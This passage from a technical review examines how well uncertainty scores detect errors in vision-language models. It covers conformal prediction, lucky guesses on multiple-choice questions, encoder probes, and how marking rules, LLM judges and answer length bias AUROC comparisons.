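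The Qwen2.5-VL result is the main conflict with Seifi and colleagues, who found that token entropy hardly changed with size. The score that improved here was label NLL, which comes from the option letter alone. The two studies may not disagree, because the flat average for token entropy combines different trends by generation, rising from 0.65 to 0.71 across the Qwen2-VL sizes and falling from 0.66 to 0.63 across the Qwen3-VL sizes. With two or three models per family, neither study can show whether size or some detail of training caused these differences.

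### Smaller answer sets in larger models

Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, reach a more confident conclusion. They tested 18 VLMs on six multiple-choice datasets and argue that larger models know better what they don't know. Their evidence comes from conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers instead of one. A larger set means more uncertainty. The simplest of their three versions works like this:

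1. On half of the questions, record the probability that the model gave to the correct option.
2. Find the cut-off that 90% of those probabilities reach.
3. On each new question, return every option whose probability reaches the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.05 and a model gives four options probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, the set contains the first three. The sets will include the correct option about 90% of the time if the new questions resemble the old ones. This guarantee holds on average, not for each question.

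| Family | Accuracy | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, 1B / 2B / 8B | 40% / 51% / 57% | 4.2 / 3.6 / 3.2 |
| Gemma 3, 4B / 12B / 27B | 42% / 50% / 54% | 4.4 / 4.0 / 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B / 72B | 43% / 56% | 4.0 / 3.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B / 13B | 32% / 36% | 4.7 / 4.6 |

Prediction sets shrink as models get larger in every family, but accuracy also rises each time. Across the 16 models with token probabilities, the correlation between accuracy and set size is about −0.96, so accuracy accounts for roughly 90% of the variation in set size. InternVL3-8B is slightly more accurate than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and has smaller sets.

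Much of this link is built into the method. If a model's first choices are right only half the time, the method has to add options to reach 90%, but it doesn't if they are already right 90% of the time. InternVL3-8B got 90.4% of ScienceQA right, and its sets averaged 1.0 options. Nearly every set was therefore the same size whether the model's answer was right or wrong, so set size could not have identified the errors, even though this result is close to ideal by Azad and colleagues' measure.

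Set sizes can differ between models with similar accuracy. Gemma 3 12B and InternVL3-2B both got about half the questions right, but Gemma's sets averaged 4.0 options and InternVL's averaged 3.6. The smaller model spread its probability more usefully, which is evidence against a simple effect of model size.

Azad and colleagues also treat lower entropy as a sign of better calibration, which is a mistake when the model is often wrong. Gemma 3 27B was severely overconfident on MMMU-Pro. Its average entropy was 0.12, about what a 97% to 3% split between two options would give, but it got only 26.7% of the questions right.

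The two remaining models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, don't expose token probabilities, so the researchers asked them to state a likelihood for each option. When they tested this method on GPT-4o mini, the stated likelihoods had an average correlation of only 0.29 with the real probabilities. The set sizes listed for Claude Haiku 4.5 are also identical on all six datasets, even though one has up to ten options per question. The results from these two models therefore add little evidence that size matters.

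### Lucky guesses on hard questions

The link between accuracy and score quality also appears within a single model. Fazla and colleagues split their results for Qwen2.5-VL-72B by type of medical image. The model got 69% of the MRI questions right, and the scores ranked its answers best on those questions. It got 34% right on endoscopy and 32% on histopathology, and no method reached an AUROC much above 0.60 on either. For every method, the AUROC gap between MRI and histopathology was larger than the overall gap between the best and worst methods.

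Across the eight image types, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was at least 0.5 in 74 of the 96 combinations of model and method. Exceptions included label NLL on Molmo-7B, where it was −0.50. Each correlation rests on only eight points, but Fazla and colleagues conclude from the general pattern that uncertainty scores fail where the model fails, and so can't serve as a safety net.

Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions would produce much of this pattern even with an excellent uncertainty score. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 40, getting 10 of those right, for an accuracy of 70%. Suppose also that the score perfectly separates known answers from guesses, giving every guess the same high value. Each wrong answer then scores higher than the 60 known answers and ties with the 10 lucky guesses, so the AUROC is (60 + 5)/70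 = 0.93. If the model knows only 12 answers and guesses 88, it gets 22 guesses right and its accuracy is 34%. The AUROC of the same score falls to (12 + 11)/34 = 0.68.

If this explanation is right, low accuracy should do less harm when the model writes its own answer, because lucky guesses are then rare. Results from Seifi and colleagues fit this prediction. When they removed the answer options from ScienceQA and MMMU, accuracy fell from 65% to 36%, but the AUROC of most methods rose.

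| | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 36% |
| AUROC, token entropy | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| AUROC, semantic entropy | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| AUROC, P(True) | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Coverage, token entropy | 0.55 | 0.23 |

Semantic entropy may have improved for another reason, since free-form answers vary more. But token entropy doesn't depend on that variety, and it improved too. Low accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily ruin a ranking, but it did cut coverage by more than half, so a system would still have had to withhold most answers.

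Whatever the cause, the uncertainty score gives a clinician choosing from a list of diagnoses little help in deciding which answers to trust on the image types where the model is least accurate. A developer can identify those types in advance by measuring accuracy on each, which is more reliable than using the uncertainty score to find them.

### When the correct option disappears

A drop in accuracy should at least raise a model's *average* uncertainty. It rarely did when Fazla and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None of the options is correct", which then became the right answer. The table shows how accuracy and two scores, rescaled from 0 to 1, changed for four of the twelve models.

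| Model | Accuracy | Change in label NLL | Change in semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 34% → 2% | −0.28 | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42% → 10% | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 43% → 31% | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47% → 31% | +0.02 | +0.10 |

Three of these models lost between 12 and 33 points of accuracy with no meaningful rise in either score. Molmo-7B became more certain while getting almost everything wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-72B is a partial exception, because its sampled answers disagreed noticeably more after the change, although the probability of its chosen letter hardly moved.

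The change also made label NLL worse at ranking answers. Its average AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.46, and it dropped below 0.5 on eight of the twelve models. A plausible reason is that the models had low confidence when they chose "none", so their right answers looked more uncertain than their wrong ones. Some of these figures are based on very few right answers, particularly for Molmo-7B. On Qwen2.5-VL-72B, semantic entropy barely changed (0.66 to 0.67) while label NLL fell from 0.72 to 0.60, so semantic entropy became the better of the two. Label NLL's advantage on medical questions may therefore depend on the correct answer being on the list.

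In the milder test, which added "none" but kept the correct option, accuracy fell by at most 7 points, so the large losses came from removing the correct option rather than from adding an extra one.

Uncertainty on the *original* question was more informative, both for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and for other models. For GPT-4.1-Mini, label NLL predicted which right answers would turn wrong with an AUROC of 0.63 under the replacement and 0.77 under the milder change, close to Qwen2.5-VL-72B's 0.65 and 0.80. Right answers that later turned wrong had higher average initial uncertainty than those that stayed right in 85 of the 96 combinations of model and method under the replacement, and in all 96 under the milder change.

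The probabilities of the other options help explain this. If a model gives the correct option 55% and another option 40%, removing the correct one leaves a wrong answer that the model is likely to choose. If it gives the correct option 99%, every other listed option has a low probability, and "none" has a better chance. Fazla and colleagues write in their summary that uncertainty "reliably anticipates" these collapses, but an AUROC of 0.65 is too low to call reliable. A developer could use the score to choose which right answers to test further, but a clinician could not use it to tell whether a particular answer will hold.

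### Evidence on the vision encoder

A better vision encoder might reduce misreadings or make them easier to detect. The available studies provide little evidence on either effect because they compare complete models.

Wang and colleagues measured how much of the variation in AUROC came from the model and how much from the source of uncertainty (a poor image, a vague question or a mismatch between the two). For the average of their sampling scores over nine VLMs, the source accounted for 57% of the variation and the model for 25%. For semantic entropy alone, the model accounted for 55% and the source for 33%. The model's share can't be attributed to the vision encoder alone, because the models also differed in their language models, training data and behavior. For example, InternVL3.5-8B refused to answer 8% of the questions with poor images, while Gemma 4 12B refused 71%. The results also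 concern unclear inputs, not wrong answers.

Kogilathota and colleagues examined the encoder more directly. For each of eight VLMs, they trained a probe to predict whether the model would answer wrongly, using the average of the encoder's image vectors before the language model had processed them.

| Model | AUROC, encoder-only probe |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.77 |
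| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.72 |
| FastVLM-7B | 0.68 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.67 |
| Phi-4-VL-5.6B | 0.62 |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 0.61 |

These results do not show that Qwen2.5-VL has the most informative encoder, because each probe had to predict a different model's errors. The questions came from six benchmarks that include photographs, optical illusions and mathematical diagrams. If a VLM made most of its errors on diagrams, a probe could predict them fairly well just by recognising a diagram. This would not work for a second VLM that had an identical encoder but made errors equally often on every kind of picture. The encoder-only probe never receives the question, so it probably relies heavily on cues such as the kind of picture.

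Probes on the language model's final hidden state for the question had an average AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.69 for the encoder-only probes. FastVLM-7B was the only model for which the encoder-only probe did better (0.68 compared with 0.61). For most models, the encoder's output alone contains much less information about the errors the model will make than the state that combines image and question.

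Isolating the encoder's effect would require VLMs with different encoders but the same language model and training data, all answering the same questions. None of the comparisons covered here does this while measuring uncertainty. Testing the effect of resolution would require giving one model the same pictures at several resolutions. Ferdous's test on food photographs included reduced resolution, but 100 photographs, with few errors in most conditions, are too little data to show how resolution affects error detection.

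A better encoder may not be enough, because in Zhang's blurring experiment the language model often failed to use a difference that the encoder had captured.

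## Correctness labels and answer length

Every AUROC for error detection depends on which answers the tester counts as wrong. Multiple-choice questions need little judgement, because the model either picks the right option or doesn't. When the model writes its own answer, the tester has to decide whether it means the same as a reference answer, and the usual methods can give opposite results.

### Four ways to mark an answer

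Suppose a question asks what a man is wearing. The reference answer is "navy coat", and the model answers "a dark blue jacket".

| Marking rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The answer must equal the reference, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles | Wrong |
| Annotator agreement | Ten people answer the question; the score is the number who gave the model's answer, divided by three, up to a maximum of 1 | 0.67 if two of the ten wrote "dark blue jacket" |
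| Word overlap (ROUGE) | The score rises with the number of words that the answer and the reference have in common | 0, because they have none in common |
| LLM judge | A language model reads the question, answer and reference, and decides whether the answer is right | Probably right |

The annotator rule, which is standard for VQAv2 and VizWiz, can accept several wordings of an answer, but only accepts the model's wording if enough annotators used it. Both this rule and ROUGE can give fractional scores, but AUROC needs every answer to be either right or wrong, so the tester also has to choose a threshold.

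The threshold for counting an answer as correct can matter as much as the choice of rule. The common ROUGE-L F1 score combines precision (the share of the answer's words that match the reference in order) with recall (the share of the reference's words that the answer matches). If the reference is "navy coat", the wrong answer "navy trousers" scores 0.5, because half the words match in each direction. The right answer "The man in the picture is wearing a navy coat" scores 0.33, because only two of its ten words match. Any threshold between those values would accept the wrong answer and reject the right one. Earlier text studies used thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, according to *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025).

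Simple scoring rules can fail badly even when the answer is a single number. On clean CLEVR counting questions, searching the answer for the reference string would have given Qwen2.5-VL-7B an accuracy of 12.7%, because a search for "3" misses "three". Wang and colleagues converted number words to digits and treated refusals as a separate outcome, which gave 98.7%. If the second figure is accurate, nearly 99% of the answers the string search marked wrong were correct, and an uncertainty test using the string-search labels would have been meaningless.

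### Random errors in the labels

Some labelling errors make every method look worse without favouring any of them. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for errors that have nothing to do with the uncertainty score. If a share *p* of the answers in each labelled class really belongs in the other class, then:

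measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2*p*) + *p*

With 10% errors in each class, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.74. The pairs of one "wrong" and one "right" answer show why:

- In 81% of pairs, both labels are correct, so the score orders the pair properly 80% of the time.
- In 18%, one label is a mistake. Both answers are then really right or both really wrong, and the score can only guess.
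- In the remaining 1%, both labels are mistakes, so the score agrees with them only 20% of the time.

The average is 0.81 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.74.

Random errors in the correctness labels pull every method's score towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same if the test is large enough. They also shrink the differences between methods, so a true lead of 0.03 would appear as 0.024, which is harder to tell from chance.

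### Errors that depend on answer length

A worse problem arises when the labels and the uncertainty score share a bias. Santilli and colleagues proved that this distorts AUROC systematically, so it can change the ranking of methods. Their main example is length. ROUGE-L F1 penalises long answers even when they are right, and uncertainty scores based on whole-answer probability tend to rise with length. Some of the agreement between the labels and the scores therefore comes from length rather than correctness.

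To see how large the effect can be, suppose a model gives 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and half of each group are long. Length is then useless for finding errors, so its true AUROC is 0.50. Also suppose that a second score, unrelated to length, has a true AUROC of 0.70.

Now suppose the marking rule wrongly marks 60% of the long right answers as wrong. The group marked wrong then has 80 long and 50 short answers, and the group marked right has 20 long and 50 short. Length alone now gets a measured AUROC of 0.66, although it is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. That is higher than the useful second score, which falls to 0.65 because 30 of the 130 answers marked wrong are really right.

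Santilli and colleagues found the same kind of change in real data, using eight uncertainty methods, seven marking rules, four models and four sets of text questions. Answer length, included as a baseline, was competitive with proper uncertainty methods under word-overlap and vector-similarity rules, but ranked last when LLM judges marked the answers. The rankings of sequence probability, perplexity (based on the average token probability) and trained probes also changed greatly with the marking rule.

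### Choosing a rule to suit a method

The effect is large enough that a researcher could make a weak method look good just by choosing the rule for marking answers correct. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested this on text question answering. For each method, they looked for the rule that ranked it in the top three most often, and compared the result with an average over several LLM judges.

| Method | In the top three, average of judges | In the top three, most favourable rule |
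|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| P(True) | 25% | 38% |
| Answer length | 31% | 56% |

With a favourable marking rule, counting the words in the answer ranked among the top three methods more than half the time. A researcher could therefore report a misleading ranking even if every calculation were correct. Researchers can best avoid this by choosing the marking rule before seeing the results, or by reporting results under several rules.

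Both of these studies used text models, so their rankings may not hold for VLMs. The mathematics still applies, because it involves only labels and scores, not the kind of input. The conditions for length bias are also common with images. Many visual benchmarks have reference answers of one or two words, while VLMs often reply in full sentences unless prompted not to.

The main VLM comparisons avoid the most severe length bias. Fazla and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, and Seifi and colleagues used an LLM judge. The LM-Polygraph benchmark, which is the text baseline, used AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts agree. Santilli and colleagues found that AlignScore was among the scoring methods closest to human marking, so length bias is less likely to explain why the benchmark's results vary with answer length.

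### How far to trust an LLM judge

The best evidence for LLM judges comes from comparing them with people. Santilli and colleagues had four people mark each of 450 text answers, and LLM judges matched the human marks more closely than word overlap or vector similarity did. ROUGE-L recall, an alternative without a length penalty, came next. It checks only whether the reference's words appear in the answer, so a model can pass by listing several guesses.

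A single judge still adds noise, because verdicts can change with the judge model, the prompt or a repeated run. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimated that with one judge, the standard deviation of a method's measured AUROC could reach 0.04. Calculating the AUROC separately for four judges and averaging the results roughly halved that deviation. In the tests by Seifi and colleagues, kernel language entropy led semantic entropy by 0.03 overall, which is less than 0.04. The lead is more reliable than this comparison suggests, because both methods used the same labels and some of the noise would cancel out, but a second judge would be a useful check.

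Two groups checked their model judges against human judgments of answers to visual questions. Kogilathota and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 answers. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini agreed with human marks on 98.3% of 350 answers.

These good results apply mainly to short answers. About two-thirds of the questions in the dataset built by Kogilathota and colleagues call for a yes or no. Khanmohammadi and colleagues told the models to answer briefly and limited answers to 64 tokens, and only 60 of their 30,514 test questions were open-ended dialogue. Neither check shows how well a judge grades a paragraph describing a photograph.

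Even 97% agreement can be too low when wrong answers are rare. Suppose a model gets 940 of 1,000 questions right, and the judge mislabels 3% of answers at random. The judge marks 58 of the 60 wrong answers as wrong, but also 28 right ones. A third of the answers marked wrong are then right, and a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.70. This example is close to the tests of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by Kogilathota and colleagues, where the judge marked only about 6% of the model's answers as wrong. They asked the judge to be lenient, which should reduce this kind of mistake, but they report only the overall agreement, which is less informative than the agreement on answers marked wrong.

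The judge can also give trained probes an advantage over P(True), which doesn't learn from the judge's labels. Both groups trained and tested their probes on labels from the same judge, so a probe can score higher by learning to predict the judge's mistakes as well as the model's. With agreement as high as 98.3%, the advantage is probably small, but testing the probes on human labels would measure it.

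A similar problem arises if one language model both judges the answers and calculates the uncertainty score. Seifi and colleagues avoided this by using a commercial model as the judge and a Qwen model to compare the samples.

### Errors in the reference answers

Kogilathota and colleagues gave GPT-4 the question, the answer and the reference, but not the image. Without the image, a judge can't detect a wrong reference or settle cases that depend on the picture. For example, if the picture shows a navy coat next to a dark blue jacket and the reference is "a navy coat", the answer "a dark blue jacket" may name the wrong garment, but the judge would probably still accept it.

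Wang and colleagues found that reference errors can be common even in computer-generated questions. They wrote 600 questions about CLEVR scenes using templates, then checked them against the complete record of the objects in each scene. They found problems with 138, or 23%:

- 21 had a reference answer that contradicted the scene.
- 93 referred to an object that the description didn't pick out uniquely.
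- 24 had more than one correct answer.

The counting questions had no problems, but 94 of the 150 questions about spatial relations did. Wang and colleagues removed all 138 problem questions before testing whether uncertainty rose on new errors. The 23% applies only to their own templates, not to other benchmarks. The audit was possible only because CLEVR records every object. Photographs have no such record, so a person would have to check each image again.

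Ambiguous questions are a particular problem for tests of uncertainty methods. If two answers are defensible but the reference lists only one, a model can reasonably split its samples between them. The tester will then mark about half of its answers wrong, and the high uncertainty will look like successful error detection.

### Length and refusals

Answer length can distort a test even when nobody has to grade the answers. When Wang and colleagues compared unclear inputs with clear ones, they also tried to separate the two groups using only the number of words in the answer.

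On Gemma 4 12B, answer length alone detected poor-quality photographs with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. The table shows this test for six models, and its last column gives the best of four sampling scores after controlling for length.

| Model | Refusals, poor / clear images | Length alone | Semantic entropy | Best score after length control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 71% / 3% | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
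| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63% / 3% | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51% / 1% | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% / 2% | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 19% / 2% | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8% / 1% | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Refusals seem to explain most of the effect. Models that often refuse to answer questions about poor images word their refusals similarly, so the refusals differ in length from ordinary answers. InternVL3.5-8B seldom refused, and the length of its answers didn't indicate whether an image was poor. Gemini 3.8 Flash is an exception, because it refused half the time and semantic entropy still beat length.

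Wang and colleagues controlled for length in two ways. They compared clear and unclear items only when their answers had the same number of words. Separately, they subtracted the usual effect of length, estimated from the clear items. They kept the lower of the two AUROCs.

The sampling scores still detected vague questions after this control, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.85 across all nine models. They were weaker at detecting mismatches between image and question, at 0.62 to 0.77, and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85 for poor images. On Gemma 4 12B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, adding a sampling score to a classifier that already used length changed the AUROC by no more than 0.01.

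The lowest result under this control, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.51, is not very stable. It rises to 0.66 if the calculation uses the length of the full answer, and to 0.73 if it uses only lengths that were common in both groups. The control is also strict, because removing the effect of refusals removes useful information. "The photo is too blurred to tell" is a sensible expression of uncertainty, but a system can detect it from one answer, so there is little reason to generate ten samples if semantic entropy mostly detects refusals.

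Refusals can affect error detection too, depending on how the tester marks them. If a refusal counts as a wrong answer, a score that only detects refusals will appear to detect errors well. In the CLEVR tests of new errors, the link between rising uncertainty and errors was significantly positive in 36% of settings. When Wang and colleagues counted an error only if the model gave a wrong number, attribute, or yes/no answer, the share fell to 28%.

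### Short answers and the 20-token limit

Adding "Answer with a short phrase" to the prompt reduced the length problem on Gemma 4 12B. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the best uncertainty score for poor images rose from 0.77 to 0.88, while length alone fell from 0.87 to 0.82. Across the four models they tested, refusals of poor images fell from 27–71% to 11–43%. However, the best score for mismatches also fell, by 0.06 to 0.07 on all four. A model that has to be brief may be less able to show that a question has several possible answers.

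The limit of 20 tokens per answer makes the length results harder to interpret. Most answers to poor-image questions reached the limit, so their lengths in tokens were nearly identical. Their word counts could still vary, because a common word is often one token and a brand name may be several. Wang and colleagues' measure of answer length may therefore partly reflect the kind of words in the answer. The limit also means that their control for length acts within a narrow range and may miss differences between the full answers.

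Cutting answers off at 20 tokens also changed some correctness labels, because a model may not have reached its conclusion by then. When Wang and colleagues graded Gemini 3.1 Pro's full answers, 188 of 4,620 labels in the CLEVR test changed, and the number of apparent new errors fell from 857 to 779. Labels changed in both directions, because a longer answer can also add a mistake.

### What one label hides in a long answer

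Long answers are hard to label as correct or incorrect, even with a perfect judge. Seifi and colleagues gave each answer a single label, so one wrong claim could make a whole description count as wrong. They point out that this label doesn't distinguish invented details from omissions, excessive caution or partly correct answers.

Giving a whole description a single correctness label also makes the test depend on length. Suppose each claim in a description has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. A description with ten claims is then entirely right about 60% of the time, and one with twenty claims about 36%. Word count would predict errors fairly well, even though the model is equally reliable on every claim.

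Marking each statement separately would remove this effect. The tester would split the description into statements such as "the man is wearing a coat" and "the coat is navy", mark each one right or wrong, and test whether the wrong ones had higher uncertainty. A system could then remove or check one doubtful statement instead of withholding the whole answer. Omissions would still need a separate measure, because they leave no statement to mark.

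Testers could also use labels on spans of text to check whether token entropy fails on long answers as completely as it appears to. Entropy may be higher on the wrong words even though it hardly predicts the label of the whole answer. If the labels also gave the type of error, testers could measure separately how well each method detects miscounting, misread text and other perceptual errors.

SHROOM-Visions, a 2026 competition on finding errors in VLM answers, has labels of this kind in English, French, Italian and Chinese. Three people marked the unsupported characters in each answer and classified the errors as invention, mischaracterisation, miscounting, misread text or other. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the leading entries.

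The three annotators disagreed a great deal about these labels. Of the characters that at least one of them marked as an error, 80 to 86% were marked by only one. Requiring a majority would therefore discard most of the text that accepting any single mark would keep. The choice between these rules could affect a comparison of uncertainty methods more than an LLM judge's occasional mistakes on short answers.

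Annotators sometimes disagree about where an error begins and ends. If a model names the wrong animal and then accurately describes the animal it named, some annotators may mark only the name as an error, while others also mark the description. Annotators also disagree about facts that can't be clearly confirmed from the picture, such as a correct guess at where a photograph was taken. They may agree more often on whether an answer contains any error.

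Ehsan and colleagues combined the judgments of five VLMs that could see the image. Agreement among these judges was informative. When all five flagged a character, an average of 2.1 of the three human annotators had marked it too, compared with 0.1 when no judge did. However, the paper's counts imply that about 45% of all human marks fell on characters that no judge had flagged. The combined judges also did worst in English, which Ehsan and colleagues attribute to longer answers and lower agreement among annotators. The high agreement on short visual answers may therefore not hold for detailed descriptions.

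Labels can record the disagreement between annotators. SHROOM-Visions scores each entry partly by how well its probabilities correlate with the share of annotators who marked each character. Testers could judge uncertainty scores on long descriptions the same way, so that a phrase marked by one annotator in three would count as less wrong than one marked by all three.
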